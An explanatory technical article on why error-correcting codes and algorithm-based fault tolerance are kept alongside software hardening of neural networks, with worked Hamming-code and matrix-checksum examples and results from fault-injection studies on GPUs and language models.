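# Why error-correcting codes and algorithm-based fault tolerance are used alongside software hardening of neural networks

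## Hardware faults in neural networks and the levels at which they can be stopped

A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance that makes a chip store or compute a wrong value. A fault can change a neural network's output, such as a word in a chatbot's answer or the label on a camera image, but often it has no visible effect. Engineers use three kinds of protection. Error-correcting codes (ECC) add extra bits to stored data so that the chip can find and restore a limited number of flipped bits. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks a computation using a mathematical relation that the result must satisfy, usually one involving the row and column sums of a matrix product. Application-level hardening changes the network, or the code that runs it, so that a wrong value does less harm.

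Application-level hardening is the easiest of these to try, since it needs no new chip or matrix library and neural networks already tolerate a good deal of numerical noise. The reasons for keeping ECC and ABFT as well depend on where faults strike, what effects they have, and which wrong values do damage.

### The path of a weight through a chip

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights. To process an input, a chip multiplies matrices of weights by activations, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. These multiplications account for most of the computation in running a large language model (Huang, Di and Li, 2026, *Not All Errors Are Equal*).

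In NVIDIA's H100, for example, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, weights start in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 80 GB of stacked memory chips beside the processor. Copies move into the L2 cache, 50 MB of storage that the whole processor shares. From there they go to the L1 cache inside one of up to 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the computing, and then to that block's 256 KB of registers. Each block has four tensor cores, circuits for matrix multiplication, which take their operands from this nearby storage, multiply them and add up the products. The results travel back out and become the next layer's input. The sizes given here come from NVIDIA's white paper on the chip.

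How far the damage from a fault spreads depends on where along this path it occurs. Each output of a layer is a sum of products, each of one weight and one activation, so a flipped bit in a weight corrupts a single output per input. If the corrupted copy is in HBM, this happens for every input until the weight is reloaded. A flipped bit in an activation can affect every output of the layer, but only for that input. An error inside a tensor core may corrupt one sum, once. The next layer then combines any wrong values with the correct ones. Language models also keep intermediate values for the earlier text in GPU memory and read them again for each new token (a word or piece of a word), so a corrupted entry can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

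Chips also compute values that are not part of the network, such as memory addresses and work schedules. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of an NVIDIA A100 while it ran small language models. In one run the flip hit an address, and the chip wrote a correct number to the wrong place. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated the circuits of a data-centre GPU and found that a single defect in the control logic that assigns tasks often corrupted 20 to 75% of a multiprocessor's output. Defects in arithmetic units usually corrupted much less, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so have most of the defects.

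### Kinds of fault and what comes of them

Engineers sort faults by how often they appear. A transient fault, also called a soft error, happens once. The textbook cause is a high-energy particle, such as a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower, which flips a bit without damaging the circuit, so writing or computing the value again gives the right result. A permanent fault is a lasting defect, which engineers often model as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. It doesn't corrupt every result, since a wire stuck at 1 is harmless whenever it should carry a 1. An intermittent fault comes from a defect that shows only under some conditions, such as a certain temperature, voltage or clock speed. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) lists electromigration (the slow drift of metal atoms in a current-carrying wire) as a cause of permanent faults and increased electrical resistance as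 a cause of intermittent ones.

Chip designers long focused their protections mainly on faults caused by particles and trusted factory tests to catch defects before a chip shipped. Gurumurthi, Sridharan and Gurumurthy, reliability engineers at the chip maker AMD, described in 2023 on the blog Computer Architecture Today how reports of wrong results from Meta's and Google's server fleets weakened that trust. Meta (2025) puts silent corruptions, many of them due to defects in the silicon, at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors with older protections in place. The comparison is rough because Meta gives no time span for either figure, but a thousandfold difference is large enough to tolerate considerable imprecision.

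What a fault leads to is a separate matter from what caused it. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that sets shared hardware standards, distinguishes four outcomes, which Tung and colleagues adopt:

- *Masked* (or benign): the program's output is the same as it would have been without the fault.
- *Corrected*: a protection finds the error and repairs it.
- *Detected unrecoverable error* (DUE): the system registers the error but cannot repair it, and usually a program crashes or a job halts.
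- *Silent data corruption* (SDC): the result is wrong and nothing signals an error.

A flipped bit in a stored weight is masked if the program never reads the weight, and corrected if ECC restores the bit. If a neighbouring bit has flipped too, ECC may only be able to detect the error, which makes it a DUE. If the memory has no ECC, the multiplication uses the wrong weight, which may or may not change the answer.

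Researchers do not agree on what counts as a changed answer, so an SDC percentage means little unless the criterion is stated. Chai and colleagues count an SDC whenever a single token differs from the fault-free run, even if the new sentence is just as good. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024), which studies image classifiers, calls an SDC "safe" if only the network's confidence shifts and "critical" if the predicted class changes.

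Even under their strict criterion, Chai and colleagues found that most single faults had no effect. Averaged over six models, one flipped bit caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6%. This masking of single faults is the best argument for relying on the network's own tolerance, but one failure in five runs is still a high rate for a network that steers a car. Many of the failures were crashes, mostly from illegal memory accesses and other invalid instructions, and changing the network's arithmetic cannot repair an illegal address. The injected flips also reached the program as ordinary register values, so the chip's ECC could not remove them first. The 21.7% is therefore the failure rate for faults that have already got past ECC.

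### Why the position of the flipped bit matters

Neural networks commonly store their numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and seven mantissa bits *m*. Apart from a few special codes, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. The number 0.5 has *e* = 126, or 01111110 in binary, and a mantissa of zero. Flipping one bit of it at a time gives very different results:

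| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (worth 128) | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Next exponent bit (worth 64) | 2^−65, about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit (worth 1) | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 |

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) work out in *RangeGuard* how much a single bit flip can change a floating-point number. The mantissa is a factor of at least 1, and flipping its top bit changes that factor by 1/2, so a mantissa flip changes the value by at most half its size. Each lower bit changes it by half as much as the bit above. A sign flip produces an error of exactly twice the value. Flipping an exponent bit worth *w* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^w, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by 2^w. Division moves the number towards zero, so the error can be no larger than the original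 number. With multiplication, the error is limited only by the largest number the format can hold.

Nearly all the danger therefore comes from one bit, the top bit of the exponent. This bit is 0 in any number with magnitude below 2, and as long as it stays 0, the magnitude stays below 2 no matter which other bits flip. Weights in trained networks mostly have magnitudes well below 1. If the top bit flips, a number with magnitude below 1 typically becomes extremely large, while one with magnitude from 1 up to 2 gets the exponent 255, which the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number", the code for an undefined result.

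Chai and colleagues confirmed this arithmetic by injecting faults into 32-bit registers, where the standard floating-point format has the same eight exponent bits. One flip changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. Flips of the top exponent bit caused SDCs in up to 24.2% of runs, while flips of low-order bits caused them in less than 1% of runs for every model. Crashes, however, were common at every bit position, because registers also hold addresses and counters, and even a small error in an address can cause a crash.

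### Three levels of protection

ECC works on stored numbers. Whenever the chip reads a word from protected memory, a small circuit compares the word with the check bits stored alongside it. The usual baseline is a SEC-DED code, which corrects any one flipped bit in a word and detects any two. According to NVIDIA, SEC-DED on the H100 covers the HBM, the L2 cache, the L1 caches and the register files, which is almost everywhere a weight is stored. The list leaves out the arithmetic units because ECC can only detect that a number has changed since the chip wrote it. If a tensor core computes a wrong sum, the chip generates valid check bits for that sum, and every later read passes the check.

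When the code finds one flipped bit, the hardware corrects it and the program continues. An error that the code can detect but not correct is more disruptive. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, the driver tries to stop the bad data from spreading, terminates the affected application and takes the faulty page of memory out of use. The code needs little extra storage. Ko and colleagues report that current GPU memories set aside 2 bytes for every 32 bytes of data, or 6.25%. The chip maker has to build in these protections, because customers cannot add them later. NVIDIA lists single-bit correction and error containment among the features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations.

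ABFT checks the next step, the multiplication itself. The matrix routine uses checksums of the input matrices to calculate what the sums of the product should be, then compares them with the sums of the actual product. A mismatch indicates an error, whether in a multiplier, an adder or an unprotected buffer, and the routine can then repeat the work or, with enough checksums, repair the wrong entry. Floating-point sums rarely agree to the last digit even on healthy hardware, so the routine treats a mismatch as an error only if it exceeds a threshold that allows for ordinary rounding.

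Esposito and colleagues class ABFT as a lower-level technique, separate from hardening of the network, although ABFT is usually software too. The distinction is practical because developers add ABFT to the matrix library, and the network calls the same multiplication as before. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes such a case. Its method for setting the threshold now runs inside production matrix routines on Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors, without changes to any model, and lowers performance by 11.98% on average.

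The model's owner is responsible for application-level hardening. Its most common form is range restriction, which clips or replaces values outside the range seen in fault-free runs. Esposito and colleagues tested three versions on image classifiers. Ranger bounds the activations, Swap ReLU6 replaces the network's activation function with one that never exceeds 6, and Adaptive Clipper also fine-tunes the weights. When a value is out of range, the network continues with a substitute that is generally not the correct value, because the code has only a range of plausible values to work from. Such a check will catch the activations produced by a weight that jumps from 0.5 to 2^127, but it will most likely miss the effect of a weight that changes from 0.5 to 0.75 or to almost zero. For training, Meta lists a related method, gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates, and warns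 that it can leave partial errors behind.

The division of labour also limits what each party can do alone. A company that rents GPUs and runs an open model can edit the model immediately, and it can replace the matrix library if it has the engineers and can accept the slowdown. It cannot choose which circuits have ECC, except by renting a different chip.

### Doing the work twice or three times

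A blunter way to catch errors in stored numbers, arithmetic and control logic is to run the computation on two units and compare the results. This is the standard against which methods that need less computation are judged. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Adding a third copy makes it possible to choose the result by majority vote. According to Tung and colleagues, detection takes about twice the work and correction three times. If permanent faults are a concern, the copies have to run on separate hardware, because a defective multiplier given the same calculation twice can produce the same wrong answer both times.

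Some commercial processors duplicate work by running the same instructions on multiple cores in lockstep, but the AMD engineers on Computer Architecture Today judge that this can be prohibitively expensive for the broader server market. Meta describes a partial version for training, which repeats steps on spare "shadow" machines at random intervals and halts the job if the results differ. Even this version requires significant changes to the training algorithm and adds data traffic. Using 6.25% more memory and slowing matrix multiplication by 12% seems a small burden compared with doubling the GPU bill, provided that these measures catch enough of the faults that full duplication would catch.

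## What coding theory guarantees about stored numbers

Storing three copies of every number for a majority vote would take 200% extra memory. An error-correcting code can repair a flipped bit with a few percent extra memory, because each check bit covers many data bits. Richard Hamming devised such a code at Bell Labs. His motive, according to *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950), was that large computing machines must perform a great many operations without an error in the final result.

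### A worked example in seven bits

Hamming's (7,4) code stores four data bits in seven positions, numbered from 1. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and the data go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit belongs to a group of positions:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The encoder sets the check bits so that every group contains an even number of 1s. For the data 1011, positions 3, 6 and 7 hold a 1 and position 5 holds a 0. Groups 1 and 4 already have two 1s each, so their check bits are 0. Group 2 has three, so its check bit is 1. The stored word is 0110011.

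If a particle flips the bit in position 6, the word becomes 0110001. When the chip reads it back, group 1 is still even, but groups 2 and 4 are odd. Adding the numbers of the failed groups gives the syndrome, 2 + 4 = 6, which is the position of the bad bit. This works because every position belongs to a different combination of groups, given by its number in binary (6 is 110, or 4 + 2). A syndrome of 0 means that all the checks passed.

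The scheme cannot correct two flips. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 2 fail, but group 4 passes because it contains both flips. The syndrome is 3, so the decoder flips position 3, which was correct, and returns the data 0101 with three wrong bits instead of the two caused by the fault.

An eighth bit, set so that the whole word has an even number of 1s, turns this into a SEC-DED code. The decoder now has two pieces of evidence:

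| Bits flipped | Parity of the whole word | Syndrome | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | 0 | Passes the word |
| One | Odd | The bad position (0 for the eighth bit) | Flips that bit back |
| Two | Even | Not 0 | Reports an uncorrectable error |
| Three | Odd | The position of some other bit | Flips a fourth bit |

The last row shows the dangerous case, in which positions 5, 6 and 7 flip. Groups 1 and 2 each contain two of the flips and pass, while group 4 contains all three and fails. The whole word has odd parity and the syndrome is 4, as if only position 4 had flipped. The decoder therefore changes position 4, returns 1100 instead of 1011 and logs a successful correction.

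Any two valid words of a SEC-DED code differ in at least four bits. A single flip leaves a word one bit away from the original and at least three bits away from every other valid word, so the decoder can correct it. Two flips can leave the word equally close to two valid words, so the decoder can only report an error. After three flips, the nearest valid word may be the wrong one, and the decoder cannot distinguish this case from a single flip.

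### What the check bits cost

With *r* check bits there are 2^r possible syndromes, and a code that corrects one flip needs a distinct syndrome for each position plus one for "no error". For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough, since the 71-bit word needs 72 syndromes and 2^7 = 128. The overall parity bit brings the total to eight check bits per 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%, which is usual in server memory.

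Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. GPU memory delivers data in blocks of 32 bytes, or 256 bits, and the same arithmetic gives ten check bits for SEC-DED. Each block comes with 16 check bits (2 bytes), the 6.25% mentioned earlier. The six spare bits make a large error less likely to look like a small one. Sixteen check bits have 65,536 syndromes, and only 272 of these point to a single flipped bit (256 data bits and 16 check bits). A burst of random flips therefore has about a 0.4% chance of producing a syndrome that the decoder treats as a repairable error.

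The saving has a price too, since all 272 bits now share one correction.

### Faults that hit many bits at once

SEC-DED suits isolated flips, but memory faults have become less isolated. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that neighbouring memory cells share support circuits, such as the driver that switches on a short row of cells. When a driver fails, all the cells it serves can fail together. In DDR5, a recent generation of server memory, most such errors stay within 16 bits of a single access. Ko and colleagues report that one driver typically serves 32 bits in HBM3, the generation of HBM used with the H100.

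Huang and colleagues ran a Phi language model on 13 benchmarks and compared one flipped bit with two flipped bits in the same weight, with the errors left uncorrected. Average accuracy was 63.97 with one flip and 61.92 with two. The loss is small, but it is an average over random positions. A machine with SEC-DED would not benefit from the network's tolerance, because it would detect the double error and usually stop the job.

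Reed–Solomon codes handle clustered errors. They group bits into symbols, of eight bits for example, and do arithmetic on whole symbols, so a symbol counts as one error no matter how many of its bits have flipped. In the simplest version, the encoder treats *k* data symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at *n* points. Two different polynomials of degree below *k* can agree at no more than *k* − 1 points, so two valid words differ in at least *n* − *k* + 1 symbols. The nearest valid word is therefore the right one if no more than (*n* − *k*)/2 symbols are wrong. Correcting each bad symbol takes two check symbols, roughly one to find it and one to restore it.

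A GPU designer could use the same 2 bytes per block for a Reed–Solomon code with 32 data bytes and 2 check bytes, written RS(34,32), which repairs any one byte. But a byte can go wrong in 255 ways, so the code assigns 34 × 255 = 8,670 syndromes to repairs, over 13% of the total. A larger error is therefore far more likely to produce one of these syndromes and be wrongly repaired. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) uses every non-zero syndrome for detection and repairs nothing.

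| Use of 16 check bits on a 32-byte block | What it repairs | Larger errors that pass as good data |
|---|---|---|
| CRC | Nothing | About 0.002% |
| SEC-DED | Any one bit | About 0.4% |
| Reed–Solomon with 8-bit symbols | Any one byte | About 13% |

Ko and colleagues report that vendors often choose SEC-DED over the byte-correcting code for this reason, and rely on checkpoints, saved states from which a halted job can restart, to handle the remaining errors. Kim and colleagues write that most systems with HBM4, the next generation, use the CRC. Both choices accept crashes in order to avoid wrong numbers. Accepting some wrong numbers to avoid crashes might suit a network that tolerates noise better, and some of the codes described below do this.

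Server memory has another defence against clustered errors, called chipkill after an IBM trademark. A memory module spreads each word over many chips, and each of the code's symbols is stored within one chip. In AMD's version, each chip contributes one 8-bit symbol and two extra chips hold the check symbols, so the code can rebuild everything a failed chip should have supplied. HBM cannot use this method because it fetches each 32-byte block from a single device to save power and gain bandwidth. If that device fails, no data remains from which to rebuild the block.

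Two flips that would each be correctable alone can also occur in the same word months apart. Scrubbing prevents most of these double errors by reading through memory at intervals, correcting single flips and writing the repaired words back. If flips occur independently, the chance of two in one word between passes grows with the square of the interval, so scrubbing twice as often halves the overall rate of double errors. Scrubbing is especially useful for weights, because they stay unchanged in memory for as long as the model is loaded. It does not help with a cluster of flips that occurs all at once or with a permanently stuck cell.

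### Codes inside the memory chip and outside it

Two separate codes protect each HBM3 block. The memory device applies its own code, called on-die ECC, before the data leave the stack. The processor adds the 2 bytes discussed so far, called system ECC, and checks them when the data arrive. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, introduced symbol-based on-die ECC with HBM3.

The on-die code is the stronger of the two. Ko and colleagues model it as a Reed–Solomon code with 16-bit symbols, in which 17 symbols carry the data and the processor's own check bits, and two more carry the device's check bits. It repairs any one symbol and requires 12.5% more cells. Two signal lines report the result of each read to the processor. Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* lists the four possible results as no error, one error corrected, several errors corrected, or errors left uncorrected.

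On-die ECC works within a bank group, one block of the device's cell arrays. After decoding, the data then cross the device's shared wiring, the vertical connections through the stack (through-silicon vias, or TSVs), tiny solder joints and the input and output circuits. A fault along that route damages data that has already been decoded, so only the system code can catch it. Some faults inside the bank group are also too large for the on-die code, such as the failure of a driver that serves 32 bits.

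Ko and colleagues simulated a billion faults of each kind in a stack with the on-die code and a CRC at the processor. The stack repaired every single flip, every adjacent pair and every cluster confined to one 16-bit symbol. It repaired only 0.003% of 32-bit clusters, detected another 99.996% without repairing them, and let about 0.001% through silently. When two unrelated single flips hit the same block, it repaired the roughly 5% of cases in which both fell in the same symbol and reported the rest. The hardware therefore prevents nearly all silent corruption from these last two kinds of fault, but it rarely keeps the job running.

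Stacking two codes can also protect data less well than using one. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on a system with a single-error-correcting code in the device and SEC-DED at the processor. The inner code turned about 45% of double errors into triple errors by flipping a correct bit. The outer code then miscorrected about 55% of those as if they were single errors. Multiplying these rates gives silent corruption in about a quarter of double errors, all of which SEC-DED alone would have detected. DDR5 requires a wrong repair by the inner code to stay within the small region where the original error occurred, so that it does not use up more of the outer code's capacity. HBM4's on-die code has no such limit.

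As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose encoding once and sharing the check bits among all the layers. The device uses 2 of the 4 check bytes to repair single flips, and the processor uses all 4 to repair either one 16-bit symbol or two separate flips. This takes 12.5% extra storage, compared with 18.8% for HBM4's separate codes.

Other designers want to remove on-die ECC. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) argues that on-die ECC forces manufacturers to ship only chips with very low raw error rates, which raises the price of memory. In *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) move all correction to the processor's memory controller. Their design is meant to exploit neural networks' tolerance of errors, but it still needs a heavier code, with long Reed–Solomon words and stronger protection for more important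 data. With one raw bit in a thousand wrong, the system kept 78% of its throughput. Language models running on it kept at least 97% of their error-free accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 94% on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

### Check bits hidden in the weights

A general-purpose code must handle any bit pattern as valid data. Trained weights are far more predictable than arbitrary data, and several codes use this to avoid the extra memory that error correction normally needs.

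*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) studies image classifiers whose weights are 8-bit integers. The format runs from −128 to 127, but more than 99% of the weights lay between −64 and 63. The top two bits of any number in that smaller range are equal, so the hardware can overwrite the second bit and later restore it by copying the first. In a group of eight weights, which takes 64 bits, seven small weights supply seven free bits, exactly enough for a (64,57) SEC-DED code to protect the remaining 57.

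The decoder needs the free bits to be in known positions, so a large weight may appear only in the eighth place of each group. The original networks did not meet this constraint, so Guan and colleagues retrained them, clipping any large weight in another place to 63 or −64 after every step. The networks recovered their 8-bit accuracy almost exactly; the largest, VGG16, lost 0.01 percentage points.

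They then flipped random bits in the weights and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost. These are the means for ResNet18:

| Share of weight bits flipped | No protection | One parity bit per weight, bad weights set to 0 | Ordinary SEC-DED | (64,57) code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10^-4 | 4.35 | 0.59 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| 10^-3 | 72.96 | 4.35 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
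| Extra memory | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

The losses in the last two columns follow from the guarantee. ResNet18 has 11.7 million weights, or about 1.5 million 64-bit words. At an error rate of 10^-4, about 30 of those words contain two or more flips, and the network tolerates them. At 10^-3, nearly 3,000 do. The parity column shows that detecting and deleting bad weights recovers most of the accuracy without correcting them. However, a bit flip cannot turn an 8-bit integer into 10^38, so these networks start with a tolerance that a bfloat16 model lacks.

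Guan and colleagues say that their hidden code protects as well as ordinary SEC-DED, which is true for one or two flips but not for three. In their code, 64 syndromes indicate an odd number of flips, and the decoder treats each one as a single-bit error, so it miscorrects every triple error. The ordinary (72,64) code has 128 such syndromes and uses only 72 of them for single-bit errors, so it miscorrects a little over half of triple errors.

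In *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network*, Lee and Yang take two bits from each weight, where Guan and colleagues took one. The resulting (64,50) code has 14 check bits in each 64-bit word, enough to correct any two bit flips. If a weight is too large to have unused high bits, the scheme overwrites its two lowest bits, which slightly reduces precision. The network needs no retraining. On average, Lee and Yang's networks kept their accuracy at error rates 15.1 times higher than with the (64,57) code. The (64,50) code still rarely corrects clustered errors. In simulations by Ko and colleagues, it repaired only 0.2% of 16-bit faults, though it detected nearly all the others.

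These codes also take time to decode, which Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) raise as an objection in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*. They instead multiply the weights by a constant before storing them and divide by it afterwards, which shrinks any error introduced in between. With one bit in 10,000 flipped, this raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet50 from 14.4% to 68.8%. For floating-point weights, though, the method works only if the top exponent bit never flips, which scaling itself does not guarantee. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh suggest securing that bit with ECC, or by keeping every weight between −2 and 2.

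*SANAI* (2026) extends hidden check bits to 8-bit language models, again with no added memory. Without protection, its models fell to chance accuracy at every non-zero error rate tested. The method is mainly a defence against deliberate bit flips. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) presents a code with the same main purpose, but it needs at least 50% more memory.

### RangeGuard: protecting the size of a number

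All the codes so far are designed to restore exact bits. RangeGuard, which Ko and colleagues published in May 2026, instead divides the number line into a few ranges and uses the ordinary 2 bytes per block to keep each value in the right one. This is close to range restriction, except that it happens in the memory controller and the check bits record the range of each individual value.

When writing a 32-byte block, the controller finds the range each value falls in and notes that range's index. It encodes the indices with a Reed–Solomon code, stores the resulting 16 check bits beside the unmodified data and discards the indices. When reading the block, the controller recomputes the indices from the stored data, which may contain errors, and runs the decoder on them. If an index has changed, the decoder recovers the original index, and the controller replaces the corrupted value with a fixed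 representative of the original range. The controller doesn't alter values whose index is unchanged.

One of their range tables for bfloat16 has four entries and uses only the exponent:

| Magnitude of the stored value | Replacement if the range changes |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 up to 4 | 2 |
| 4 up to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

If the top exponent bit of a stored weight of 0.5 flips, the value becomes 2^127. Its range changes, so RangeGuard's controller replaces it with 0.5. The replacement is exact only by chance, since a weight of 0.01 would also come back as 0.5 after the same flip. RangeGuard doesn't repair a flip that turns 0.5 into 0.75, −0.5 or almost zero, because the range stays the same. It accepts these small errors so that it can survive large ones. SEC-DED would restore the exact weight in all of these cases, provided that only one bit in the block had flipped.

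Ko and colleagues describe two settings, both of which treat a 32-byte block as eight regions of 32 bits:

- *RS(10,8) with 8-bit symbols* repairs one region, up to 32 flipped bits. Each bfloat16 value gets one of 16 ranges, so replacements are closer to the original.
- *RS(12,8) with 4-bit symbols* repairs two regions, up to 64 flipped bits. Each bfloat16 value gets one of four ranges.

RS(10,8) and RS(12,8) both contain any single fault up to a 32-bit cluster. When a single bit flip and a 32-bit cluster hit the same block, RS(12,8) always contains the damage. RS(10,8) contains it in 75% of cases and reports an uncorrectable error in the rest.

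Ko and colleagues tested accuracy by injecting a mixture of single bit flips, adjacent pairs and clusters into the weights and activations of ResNet-50, which classified images, and two Llama language models, which answered multiple-choice science questions. They did 100 runs at each error rate.

| Model | Error rate at which accuracy drops sharply without protection | Highest error rate with near-normal accuracy under RangeGuard |
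|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 10^-8 | 10^-7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 10^-10 | 10^-7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | About 10^-10 | 10^-6 |

Language models gained by a factor of 1,000 or more, and the image classifier gained by a factor of about ten. The finer ranges of RS(10,8) worked better for ResNet-50 and Llama-3.2, while the stronger correction of RS(12,8) worked better for Llama-3.1. The hardware is small, and the extra clock cycle per read lowered the instruction rate by 0.008% in simulations of an older NVIDIA GPU.

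These results are good evidence that a few check bits are more useful when they protect magnitude. Exact codes are still needed because even a small error in an address or a program instruction is harmful. RangeGuard therefore marks each region of memory with a tag and can keep ordinary SEC-DED for data that must be recovered exactly. The chosen ranges also have to fit the model. In Ko and colleagues' tests, accuracy declined sharply when the assumed spread of values was much too narrow or too wide.

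### Where the guarantee ends

A memory code certifies that the word read equals the word written, provided that no more bits or symbols have gone wrong than the code allows for. The algebra shows why it can certify nothing else. A decoder computes the syndrome by multiplying the word it reads by a fixed matrix *H*, chosen so that *Hc* = 0 for every valid word *c*. If a fault adds an error pattern *e* after the write, the syndrome is

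*H*(*c* + *e*) = *Hc* + *He* = *He*

The syndrome depends only on errors introduced between encoding and decoding, not on the data, so the same code works for weights, text and program instructions. It therefore can't show whether *c* was the right word to store. A wrong sum from a tensor core, once encoded, passes every later syndrome check.

RangeGuard has the same limit. It records the range of whatever value reaches the controller, so if the arithmetic units output an erroneous 2^127, the controller preserves it. Range restriction inside the network could still catch the error.

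A chip also cannot simply carry the check bits through the calculation. In Hamming's code, combining two valid words with exclusive-or, which compares them bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, produces another valid word. For example, combining the stored words for 3 and 5 this way gives the valid word for 6, which is neither their sum nor their product. A check that stays valid through a matrix multiplication has to use ordinary addition and multiplication.

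*Repair Brain Damage* (2026) builds a code of that kind. It imposes linear equations in real numbers on a network's weights and intermediate results, so one scheme covers both memory faults and arithmetic errors. The code can be added after training and needs no extra parameters. Detecting errors takes little computation, but correcting them requires solving an optimisation problem, and the paper leaves an efficient method for this to future work.

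## What checksum algebra guarantees about a matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication preserves ordinary sums, unlike Hamming's check bits. Adding up the rows of a matrix and then multiplying gives the same numbers as multiplying first and then adding up the rows of the product. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, built a code on this fact and gave ABFT its name. They intended it for grids of cheap processors, with one processor for each entry of the result. An n-by-n grid needs 2n + 1 extra processors for the sums, or about 2% more when n = 100.

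### Huang and Abraham's scheme

Let A have M rows and K columns, and let B have K rows and N columns, so that C = AB has M rows and N columns. Write e for a column of ones of whatever length fits. Then eᵀA is a row holding the column sums of A, and Be is a column holding the row sums of B. The routine attaches eᵀA to the bottom of A and Be to the right of B, then multiplies the enlarged matrices. The result is C with an extra row, (eᵀA)B, and an extra column, A(Be). Matrix multiplication is associative, so

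(eᵀA)B = eᵀ(AB) = eᵀC

A(Be) = (AB)e = Ce

The extra row must therefore equal the column sums of C, and the extra column must equal its row sums.

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, so the column checks are 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, so the row checks are 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. The enlarged product is:

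| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column check | 62 | 72 | 134 |

Suppose a faulty multiplier produces 47 instead of 43. Row 2 now adds up to 97 instead of 93, and column 1 adds up to 66 instead of 62. Row 1 and column 2 still match their checksums. The wrong entry must therefore be where row 2 and column 1 cross. Both sums are too high by 4, so the routine subtracts 4 from that entry to recover 43.

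Huang and Abraham proved that any two valid tables of this kind differ in at least four entries. SEC-DED words have the same minimum distance, but it is measured in bits rather than entries. In these tables, a wrong entry counts as one error no matter how many of its bits are wrong. Four errors can cancel if, for example, 19 and 50 each rise by 1 while 22 and 43 each fall by 1, because every row and column still adds up correctly.

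Errors that mask each other are most plausible when one defective unit computes many entries. A processor can compute at most 2n − 1 suitably placed entries of an n-by-n table without the risk that its errors mask each other. If the H100's 528 tensor cores share a 4,096-by-4,096 result evenly, each computes about 32,000 entries, well past the limit of 8,191. The checks are then likely, but not certain, to detect a defective core. For random errors, Huang and Abraham put the chance of escaping every check at no more than 1 in 1,024 for n = 9, and it halves with each further row.

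### Errors that arrive before the checksums

Now suppose that a memory fault changes B's 7 to 9 before the routine reads B. The row sums of B become 11 and 17, and everything that follows uses the wrong number consistently:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 23 | 22 | 45 |
| Row 2 | 51 | 50 | 101 |
| Column check | 74 | 72 | 146 |

Both entries in column 1 are wrong, and every check passes. The checksum relation shows only that C is the product of the matrices the routine read. ECC has to check that those were the right matrices. The two guarantees complement each other with little overlap, which is the main reason for keeping ECC underneath ABFT.

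A checksum saved before B was corrupted can reveal the error. Suppose the routine kept the row sums of B, 11 and 15, from when the model was loaded. The expected row sums of the product are then still 41 and 93, but the rows of the bad product add up to 45 and 101, so both row checks fail. The column checks still pass because the routine computes them from the corrupted B, so there is no failed column to show which entries to repair. The routine can still respond to the failed row checks by reloading the weights. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) describes computing weight checksums once, offline, mainly to save time.

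Activations are new for every input, so no such copy exists for them. The nearest substitute is a sum computed when the activations are produced. Kosaian and Rashmi describe layers that sum their outputs at the end of the multiplication routine, just after the activation function, and pass the sum to the next layer as its checksum. This would expose errors introduced later, as the activations pass through memory. A routine that computes the sum only when it reads the activations can't detect those errors, because it has no earlier sum to compare against.

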